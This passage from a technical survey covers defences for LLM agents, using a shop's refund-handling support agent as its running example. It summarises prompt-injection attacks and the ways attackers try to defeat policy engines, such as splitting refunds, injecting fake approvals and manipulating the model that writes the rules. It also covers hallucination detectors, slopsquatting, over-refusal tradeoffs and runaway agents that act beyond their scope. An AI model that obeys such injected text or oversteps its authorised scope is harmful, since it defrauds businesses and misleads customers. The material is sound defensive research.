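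The four $100 refunds get through because the policy checks each call separately, which lets an attacker split a large refund into small ones. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total refunded per order. The engine should read that total from the payment records, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the limit by spreading the refunds over four emails and four sessions.

The false returns policy passes because the engine checks who receives the reply, not whether it is true.

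### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the model that plans the task away from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later project that builds on it, describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes the task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
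3. If the program needs information from an email or web page, a quarantined model extracts it. This model's answer becomes a value in the program and never reaches the planner as an instruction.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

The labels are needed because an attacker who can't add a step may still change the data that a planned step uses. If the plan is to send a contract to the address in Bob's notes, someone who can edit the notes can redirect the contract. A policy function could block the call, because the new address does not belong to anyone allowed to read the contract.

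This is information-flow tracking, which passes labels from the inputs of a computation to its result. Integrity labels record whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and confidentiality labels record who may see it. Tether applies sensitivity labels to files and has to estimate whether a script copied data from one file to another. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program itself, so it can track each value more precisely.

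A program can leak information without copying it. If it sends an email only when a secret number exceeds 100, anyone who receives the email learns that the number is above 100. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, one through an error the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the choice of Python, whose exceptions and loose treatment of data types make it hard to prove where information can flow.

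For the support agent, the trusted request would be the shop's instructions. The program might extract the order number and the complaint from the email, look up the order, and issue a refund if the complaint qualifies. A hidden instruction in the email could not add a step that emails an outside address. But it could make the quarantined model output that the parcel arrived damaged, and the program would then issue the refund. A rule against refunds that depend on untrusted text would block this refund, but also nearly every legitimate one.

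Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks in which an important action has to depend on untrusted content. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action. But the attacker can try to deceive that person, and people who see many requests start approving them without much thought.

### Rules that remember the session

A rule on a single call can't express "pay back the person who sent me money last week", because nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the list of transactions. A list of permitted tools would have to allow any payment to anyone. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google, uses rules that refer to earlier calls and their results.

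Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no outside content, and writes a policy that describes the permitted sequences of calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, then permits one payment to Acme for an amount listed in them. The engine turns the policy into a state machine like Schneider's monitor for reading and sending, except that it also stores values.

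Sapien has two more ways to handle requests that it can't translate fully in advance. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed on a certain web page, the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills after the agent has fetched that page. If a rule depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the engine asks a model a yes-or-no question. An injection may fool this model, but the remaining rules still apply, so the attacker can't add a new recipient or make an extra call.

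Even with these devices, a customer's email would not be a safe source for a policy. If the shop told Sapien to follow the email's instructions, the model would fill the gap with permissions the attacker had requested. The shop could still use the policy language for its own fixed rules, such as requiring the agent to look up an order before refunding it.

### Combining authority with the origin of data

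PACE makes two checks immediately before each call. For the authority check, it turns the user's authenticated request into capabilities, which specify the permitted operations, resources and arguments, along with a budget and an expiry time. It then lists the effects of the proposed call and checks whether a capability covers each one. For the provenance check, it keeps a graph of where values came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it tries to cut the path, often by blocking the call.

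Li and colleagues proved security properties for a strict version of PACE, but they tested a looser one. The tested version can restore a call that the provenance check blocked, as long as the authority check approves it. The proofs therefore don't cover every action in the experiments.

They also tested each part separately in 1,167 test cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. On AgentDojo, a widely used collection of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted injections, either check alone reduced attack success from 37% to zero. But the agent completed only 14% of its tasks with the provenance check alone, compared with 65% with the authority check alone and 77% with neither. The provenance check evidently prevents most of the agent's work because it blocks every unsafe action that untrusted data might have influenced.

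### Results on a shared benchmark

The designs' published results overlap most on AgentDojo. The table gives the change from an unprotected agent to a protected one.

| System and tester | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | See the repeat test below |
| CaMeL, its designers | o3 | None within its threat model | 84% → 77% | 2.8 times the input tokens |
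| CaMeL, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% → 36% | 74% → 57% | Not in the main results |
| PACE, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% → 8% | 74% → 72% | Not in the main results |
| Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues | Four models | 100% → 5–7% still possible | 1–5 fewer of 97 | 66–144 seconds per task, up from 12–62 |

The attack figures measure different things. Progent's 1.0% is the share of planted attacks that worked, and some of the others would have failed without Progent because the model ignored them. Li and colleagues report the figure for the worst group of attacks for each model. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the agent completely, then check whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. Sapien's higher figure of 5–7% therefore does not mean that it performed worse than Progent. Under the same assumption,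 a plain list of permitted tools leaves 13–17% of the attacks possible.

With Progent, attack success was 1.0% even though the test approved every expansion of the rules automatically. It was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to check. On ASB, another injection benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

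The two CaMeL results disagree sharply. The figures from CaMeL's designers come second-hand, through Narisetty and colleagues, while Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves to compare it with PACE. Different models, policies or definitions of success could each explain part of the gap. CaMeL reduced task completion in both tests, however, and the loss was far worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed at most 4% of the tasks there, compared with 63–75% for unprotected agents. CaMeL is poorly suited to such tasks because its planner has to write the whole program before reading anything.

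Defenses that do well on AgentDojo don't do well against every kind of attack. The MCPTox benchmark hides its instructions in tool descriptions. Li and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Progent reduced attack success on MCPTox only from 87% to 46%, while the agent's refusals rose from 28% to 78%. Progent's rule-writing model reads the tool descriptions, which may partly explain these results. Sapien's model reads them too, and Tiffany and colleagues explicitly assume that the descriptions are accurate. PACE held attack success on MCPTox below 3% with all three models, but on InjecAgent, another of its eight benchmarks, 31% of the enhanced attacks succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna.

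Sapien's results were also weaker on longer tasks. Toolathlon has 108 such tasks, which often take dozens of steps, and more than 600 tools. The researchers wrote 212 attack goals that misuse the tools each task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of these attacks, about twice as many as the list of permitted tools did. Of the attacks that remained possible, 84% depended on the meaning of the content, as when an agent that should report a job candidate's rejection writes "strong hire" instead. The shop's undeserved refund and false returns policy are attacks of the same kind.

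Sapien's delay comes almost entirely from writing the policy. The fixed checks take less than a millisecond per step. A team that writes one policy for all its tickets would avoid most of that delay.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the rules

Narisetty and colleagues doubt the near-zero attack success rates because they come mostly from fixed tests. The AgentDojo attacks predate Progent and CaMeL, so a low score shows resistance to known attacks, not to an attacker who has studied the defence. Detectors and specially trained models had similarly low scores until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 such defences.

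The comparison has limits, as the researchers acknowledge. Rewording can fool a classifier, but it can't make 400 less than 100. An attacker who faces a policy engine has to find some other route:

- reach the goal through calls that the rules allow
- manipulate the model that writes or updates the rules
- make untrusted data appear to come from a trusted source
- persuade the person who approves exceptions
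- leak information through errors or the timing of permitted actions.

Narisetty and colleagues tried to manipulate the model that writes Progent's rules. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add a permission for it. Shi and colleagues had tested similar attacks on Progent, their own system, using GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues instead used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups and ran the test three times.

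| Task group | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent remained effective in the test, but the test provides little evidence about stronger attackers. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, so including those tasks only lowers the average attack success rates. Excluding them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

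Oddly, an attack designed to beat Progent did worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They didn't try the disguised attack on an unprotected agent, which would have shown whether it did worse because of Progent or because of its weak wording. They used a single handwritten template and didn't search automatically for better wording. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same principle, though they describe the result as preliminary and call for harder tests.

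The drawbacks are clearer. The protected agent completed 27% of its tasks, compared with 45% without protection, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o. A small model probably writes worse rules, so a deployer who uses one to save money may see more tasks fail.

Li and colleagues ran an automated adaptive search against PACE, with up to 50 attempts per case. It reached 21 of 30 attack goals on the unprotected agent and none on the agent protected by PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 goals also required something outside the user's request, which is what PACE's authority check tests for.

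Neither adaptive test therefore included the easiest attack on the shop, which is to ask for a refund that the rules allow. Sapien's analysis comes closer to testing this, because it searches for harmful sequences of permitted calls. On Toolathlon, it found such sequences for about a third of the attack goals.

### Objections from practice

**Policies take a lot of work to write**, and the amount depends on how much the agent does. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for 750 risky programming scenarios and 12 for 250 dangerous robot tasks. The shop's policy has only five rules because its agent does one job. Much of the effort goes into giving the engine reliable access to facts such as the original payment method.

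For a general assistant, a model has to write the rules, with uneven results. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky programs in AgentSpec's tests and 71% of the dangerous cases for the robot. One of the robot rules banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A person who reads the rules can quickly correct one like that.

**Policies block useful work, but how much varies widely.** On AgentDojo, Progent with GPT-4o barely reduced the number of completed tasks, while PACE's provenance check alone reduced it by more than four fifths. Many of Sapien's failures came from small mismatches between a rule and the real data. For example, one rule expected "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

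Agents can sometimes work around a refusal. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 31% of the refusals, because the blocked call was often the one action the task required.

In the shop example, the payment rule would block a refund to a customer whose original card has expired. The engine should pass that case to staff instead of refusing it. A deployer can find many such cases beforehand by running the policy over past tickets and counting the legitimate refunds it would have stopped.

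**Policies don't control what a permitted program does once it starts.** This is the most serious objection for coding agents. If a tool runs arbitrary Python code, the engine can inspect the code but can't generally determine its effects. Tiffany and colleagues disabled such a tool for every agent in their Toolathlon test and restricted another that runs terminal commands, so their results don't cover agents with unrestricted code execution. Progent's proxy version also can't check an agent's built-in tools, because calls to them don't pass through the proxy.

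Deployers can respond by giving agents narrower tools. If the shop's refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always pays the original card, the agent cannot specify another card. Agents that must run code also need operating-system rules that cover the programs they start.

### Adoption in frameworks and cloud services

These designs work with common agent software, but the researchers built most of the published integrations themselves. Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a popular agent framework. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Microsoft's AutoGen and the coding agent OpenHands. For the first two, a developer adds a small component to the agent's code, and for OpenHands the user only redirects its connections through Progent's proxy. Tiffany and colleagues wrote Sapien as a prototype library for Google's Agent Development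 Kit. CaMeL is harder to add because the developer has to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's planner and interpreter.

These integrations show that the designs are practical to install, but not that framework makers ship them as standard or that many companies use them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do offer general languages for access rules in their cloud services, and Cedar is another. Shi and colleagues consider the existing languages unsuited to agents whose permissions change during a task. The shop's rules stay the same for every ticket, so a general language could probably express them, as long as the harness sends every tool call through the check and supplies the customer and payment details from the shop's own records.

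## Experiments with hallucination detection and output checking

The shop's policy engine checks who receives a reply, so it lets the invented 90-day returns policy go out to the right customer. To stop that reply, the harness needs a component that checks the text. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that several popular detection methods are worse at catching confident errors than early results suggested. Invented package names and order numbers are easier to catch because a program can look them up.

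### Supported by the documents, or true

Whether the supplied documents support an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls the first intrinsic faithfulness and the second extrinsic factual precision. The shop's agent could get any combination of the two:

| Reply | Supported by the shop's documents? | True? |
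|---|---|---|
| Returns are open for 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| The same reply, after the shop cut the period to 14 days but forgot to update the document | Yes | No |
| Refunds arrive within five days, which is right but in no document | No | Yes |
| Returns are open for 90 days | No | No |

A check against the documents passes the second reply and flags the third.

System calls don't record whether a reply is supported or true, because that depends on how its content compares with a document or with the world. If the returns policy is in a separate file, a log might show that the agent answered a question about returns without opening it. That would be a useful clue, but an agent can also open the file and misstate the policy.

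### How semantic entropy works

When a model makes up an answer, it may make up a different one the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector on this. They call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The detector has three steps:

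1. The harness puts the same question to the model several times, typically ten, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
3. The detector computes the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.)

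Suppose the harness runs the question "How long do customers have to return shoes?" ten times. Seven answers are 90 days, two are 30 days and one is 60 days. The entropy is then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers are 90 days, H is 0, the same score as for ten correct answers. The University of Oxford (2024) quotes Farquhar: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The score also doesn't show which group of answers is correct. If the seven matching answers had been the correct 30 days, H would still have been 0.80.

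Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets and measured AUROC, the same metric as the AUC used for the injection detectors. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one about 79% of the time. Entropy without the grouping step reached 0.691. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, and their answers were about one sentence long. The researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

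Longer answers are harder to check, because two versions of a paragraph may differ only in which facts they mention. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. This method beat two simpler ones on a test of 150 claims about 21 people. It also takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim, a reply with ten claims needs 60 extra answers, plus the comparisons to group them.

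### Weaker results on newer models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 detection methods for the bank BNY, using seven datasets and four models. With GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. On four of the seven datasets, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The main reason is that the sampled answers often agreed even when they were wrong. All samples fell into one group, giving an entropy of zero, for 39% of the wrongly answered questions in a set of ambiguous questions and 99% of those in a set of financial summaries.

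However, the test may understate how well the original method works. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, rather than by whether the answers imply each other. Two dates that differ only in the year have very similar embeddings, though neither implies the other. With GPT-5.4, a variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of forming groups scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the standard version. The samples therefore contained useful differences that the grouping discarded.

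Disagreement can also be harmless. For example, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers to a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

Another signal is the probability the model gave to each word as it wrote the answer. Pawar and colleagues built a score that adds the average uncertainty over the possible next words to the variation in the model's confidence from one sample to the next. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate for each word, so the first part was zero and the score used only the variation. Its AUROC with that model ranged from 0.56 on the financial summaries, with ten samples per question, to 0.81 on the cheques, with 20. The score can help where the samples agree, but depending on the dataset, 21–56% of the wrong answers in single-group cases looked more certain than a typical correct one. A classifier trained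 on both signals came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs labelled examples from the deployer's own field. Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on three datasets, but hardly any more on the financial summaries or on long answers about regulatory filings. The long-answer set has only 30 questions, too few to show much about which method is best there.

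*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) retested 14 detection methods on two models. It counted only confident wrong answers as hallucinations, a definition it found in just 35% of recent papers. The methods mostly gave their highest scores to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. A customer can see that uncertainty herself, so she needs less help with those answers than with one like the shop agent's 90-day policy, which it stated without hedging.

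### Detectors that read a model's activations

Probes like those Fomin tested on injections can also look for hallucinations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. The simplest probe, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, estimates the probability of a hallucination as σ(w·u). Here u is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, w is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The position can be just before the answer starts or near its end. A probe needs no extra samples, so it adds very little delay.

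*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for some of these detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA and MIND read activations, while perplexity measures how improbable the generated words were under the model's own predictions.

| Detector | Questions and answers | Answers from retrieved documents | News summaries | Tool calls |
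|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

SAPLMA scored best here, but it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset. Fomin measured the advantage this gives injection probes, and it matters just as much for hallucination detection. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that such detectors were close to guessing on data unlike their training set, even when both sets contained similar kinds of questions. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes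 trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap.

The evidence also conflicts on whether probes beat simpler signals. In the table, SAPLMA beats perplexity on every task. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and found the opposite in every model above 410 million. In those models, the model's confidence in its output detected errors better than a probe did, by as much as 0.157. The two studies used different models, probes and questions, so deployers would have to test both signals on their own data. The second study identifies one clear use for probes, flagging a question before the model has written anything. The harness could then fetch another document or pass the question to staff. Adjusting the activations to correct the answer failed in all seven models.

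The shop's hosted model probably doesn't expose its activations. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) avoids this problem by having a separate open model read the finished text and probing that model's activations. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.98 at detecting unsupported passages in news summaries. On artificial contradictions it reached only 0.70, or 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version.

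### Checking each claim against the sources

A groundedness check asks only whether the supplied documents support the answer. It splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the text. Suppose the returns policy allows returns of unworn goods within 30 days and promises refunds to the original card. *HalluGuard* (2025) distinguishes the three possible results:

| Claim in the agent's reply | Result |
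|---|---|
| We will refund your original card | Grounded in the source |
| You can return the shoes within 90 days | Contradicts the source |
| The refund will arrive within five days | The source can't confirm it |

*GSAR* (2026) describes two widely used designs. Vectara's HHEM is a trained classifier that gives the whole answer one label. RAGAS has a language model judge each claim and reports the share that the sources support, which would be one third for this reply.

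The share of correct claims in a reply can hide an error in the one claim that matters. If the agent includes its invented policy alongside nine correct claims about the order, the reply scores 90%. *GSAR* also criticizes these methods for counting a claim backed by a tool's result the same as one backed by general knowledge. The shop would do better to hold any reply that contradicts the policy, whatever its score.

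If a checker holds a reply whenever it flags a claim, it is more likely to hold a correct reply by mistake when the reply is long. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, with independent errors, will hold 6% of correct replies with three claims and 33% of those with twenty.

The shop should compare replies only with its own documents and records. If the checker also counts the customer's email as a source, it will treat "a supervisor has approved your refund" as grounded, because the hidden text in the email contains that claim.

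Some checks compare an answer with its source without using a language model as the judge. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) extracts values from an answer, looks for exact or close matches in the source, checks the arithmetic between fields, and abstains if the combined score is too low. This would probably flag "90 days", since the policy contains no 90, but it could easily pass "your refund will arrive within 30 days", because the number is in the policy even though the claim is not. Matching therefore can't rule out hallucination, despite the paper's title.

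OpenHalDet suggests that hallucinations are hard to detect. The best detector for each of the four models had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 on answers based on retrieved documents, and only 0.67 to 0.70 on news summaries. But its detectors rely on samples, word probabilities or activations, and none is a dedicated groundedness checker like HHEM. A language model labeled the responses by judging whether each one matched the dataset's reference answer, so part of the error may come from wrong labels.

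### Checking answers with formal logic

Formal checking uses a proof instead of comparing texts. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the version sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The customer uploads a document, a language model extracts its rules and variables, and the customer reviews and tests them. When the agent later answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a logic engine determines whether the answer contradicts the rules.

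The shop's rule might be:

```
returnable requires days_since_purchase <= 30 and unworn
```

If the agent tells the customer she can return shoes bought seven weeks ago, the translation is `returnable = true` and `days_since_purchase = 49`. The engine can prove that these contradict the rule. If she bought the shoes last week and the agent simply says yes, the answer is consistent with the rule but assumes the shoes are unworn. The service reports such assumptions, and the agent can then add the condition to its reply.

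The proof is reliable only if the model translates the text correctly. If the model turns "seven weeks" into 7 days, the engine applies the rules correctly but approves the wrong facts. The engine also doesn't check claims for which the policy has no variable. In an example from AWS, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late, and the claim could pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service doesn't protect against prompt injection, and it currently works only in English.

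AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a tool that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations into logic. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to verify the translation itself. It certifies a logical formula only if the formula is equivalent to a reading of the sentence produced by a separate linguistic analysis, and it can abstain if the result is inconclusive. The certification therefore depends on the linguistic analysis, which could still produce a reading that no person would accept.

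AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a vendor's best case. A checker that approves 99% of correct answers can still approve many wrong ones, so buyers also need to know how often it approves wrong answers.

There is equally little evidence on delay. AWS warns that the check adds time, especially for policies with many variables, and that it needs the complete response, so a chat window can't show the text as the model writes it. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a copy of an AWS customer story, reports that an education company cut its response time from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds with ten rules. These times cover the whole response, so they don't show how long the check takes.

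### Invented packages and tool arguments

A coding agent may act on a hallucination by trying to install a software package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the agent installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. In a 2025 study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

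Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, close to the rate for earlier commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did no worse than the rest, unlike earlier open models, though smaller open models may still do worse. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several providers.

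A harness can catch these names by checking whether they exist in the package registry, but a careless check can flag correct code. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used outdated lists and counted some correct code as wrong because a Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it. Fixing these and some smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

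A package that exists can still be unsafe. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 were in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A company can avoid most of this risk by letting agents install only packages from an approved list.

The same reasoning applies to tool arguments. A schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts, catches calls with the wrong form. A lookup catches values that don't exist, but neither check catches a plausible value that is wrong.

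| What the model supplies | Exact check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Package name | Look it up in the registry | A registered package with malicious code |
| Tool name and argument types | Compare with the schema | A well-formed call with wrong values |
| Order number | Look it up under the logged-in customer | A different order by the same customer |
| Refund amount | Compare with what the customer paid | A refund that isn't due |
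| Return period in a reply | Compare with the policy record | The right number in a false sentence |
| Reason for the refund | None | Any believable reason |

*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by using a formally verified procedure to decide whether a reviewed policy allows a tool call. Its guarantee holds only if the policy and the recorded facts are right. If the agent invents a report of damage and the harness stores it as a fact, the procedure will allow the refund. Detectors can help with such cases. The probes in OpenHalDet did best on tool calls, but with an AUROC of 0.93, they are still far less reliable than a lookup.

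### What happens to a flagged answer

A score changes nothing until the harness acts on it. AWS's service, for example, only reports its findings, and the customer's software decides whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the user a question. The shop has four main options:

- **Withhold the reply.** The false statement doesn't go out, but neither does the rest of the email.
- **Abstain.** The agent tells the customer that it can't answer.
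- **Cite the source.** The reply quotes the relevant policy. A program can check exactly whether the quoted words are in the document, though whether they support the claim still takes judgement.
- **Send it to a person.** The customer waits longer, and staff have to read the flagged replies.

All except citation lose the shop some correct answers. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 replies, of which 200 contain a false statement, and a detector catches half of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It stops 100 false replies and holds up 490 correct ones, so about 17% of its alarms are real. The share of false replies among those sent falls from 2% to about 1.1%. At two minutes each, staff would need about 20 hours to read the flagged replies. That may be worth the time if a false promise costs the shop a pair of shoes, and not worth it if most errors are trivial.

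AUROC doesn't directly show how the accuracy of the remaining answers changes as a system refuses more of the uncertain ones, so Farquhar and colleagues measured that too. Their measure is closer to what a deployer needs to know. OpenHalDet, by contrast, excludes every response in which the model abstained.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Churilov recorded how often each model declined or returned no usable code. The last column below is the share of prompts that produced an invented package divided by the share the model answered.

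| Model | Prompts without a usable answer | Invented package, share of all prompts | Invented package, share of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini left almost a third of the prompts unanswered, which is the only reason it looks safest across all prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so other settings might give different results.

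Stricter rules also lead to more refusals of harmless requests. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model estimate which facts hold in a conversation, then applies explicit rules to them. On a test of harmful requests, it cut unsafe answers from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a language model acting as judge. But it refused 14.4% of harmless requests, while the judge refused 5.2%. These rates won't carry over to questions about returns, but a shop that tightens its threshold should expect a similar tradeoff.

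The shop can avoid this trade-off for the few facts that matter most by not letting the model write them. The harness could detect when a reply concerns returns and insert the current policy word for word from the shop's records. The agent could still choose the wrong passage. It could also contradict the right one in the next sentence, though the customer would then at least have the correct policy to read. A check on the rest of the reply would therefore remain useful.

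## Tests of limits, stopping and rollback for runaway agents

The shop's support agent can also cause harm by continuing when it should have stopped. Runaway behaviour takes three forms, which can occur together:

| Form | Example at the shop | Would a processor or memory limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition without progress | The agent retries a failing refund all night | Rarely |
| Spending without bound | The agent rereads a customer's whole history before every step, and each step succeeds | Rarely |
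| Actions beyond the authorised scope | A customer asks about one late parcel, and the agent refunds every order shipped that day | No |

Processor and memory limits apply to the machine that runs the harness, so they can stop an endless script that the agent started there. But a harness that uses a remote model spends much of its time waiting for answers, and its memory use grows slowly. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 1,000 steps add roughly 8 MB of English text, which fits easily in a container with a 512 MB limit.

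A runaway agent's bill grows much faster than its number of steps, because each step resends the earlier context. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and nothing is truncated, n steps use 1,000n(n + 1) input tokens. That is about 10 million tokens for 100 steps and 1 billion for 1,000 steps, or about $10 and $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

Even with discounts for repeated text, the total cost grows with the square of the number of steps. Truncating the history helps more. If the harness sends only the latest 50,000 tokens at each step, 1,000 steps consume about 49 million tokens. But the agent may then repeat a failed action because the record of its first attempt is gone.

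### Limits on steps, time, calls and money

The harness can check its limits before every model call and every tool call. When the agent reaches one, the harness saves the state of the task and passes the ticket to staff. The shop needs several limits because each misses something:

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per ticket | Long loops | One step that starts a costly job |
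| Time per ticket | A call that never returns | Many fast refunds within the time allowed |
| Calls per tool | Repeated refunds or emails | A harmful first call |
| Money per ticket and per day | Growing prompts and paid services | Harmful actions that cost the agent little |

Before each call, the harness should check that the amount already spent plus the call's highest possible price is within the budget, or the last call can exceed it. The harness should also store its counters outside the container, because Kubernetes may restart a crashed harness with every counter at zero. Helper agents need to share their parent's limits. Otherwise an agent with a limit of 20 steps could start 20 helpers with 20 steps each.

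Common agent frameworks offer step limits, but developers sometimes omit them or put them in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely. Their tool traces the path from a model's output to the next call and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path. For example, a limit on an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting it.

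The tool reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. A quarter were unlimited retries, like the shop's overnight refund attempts. Another loop was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for a real answer to the history and called the model again, with no limit on the number of calls.

These projects are 0.7% of the total, which is a minimum because the tool looks for missing limits in the code and misses agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible there. The researchers confirmed the loops by inspecting code, which shows that a loop could run forever but not how often this happens.

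### Detecting repeated calls

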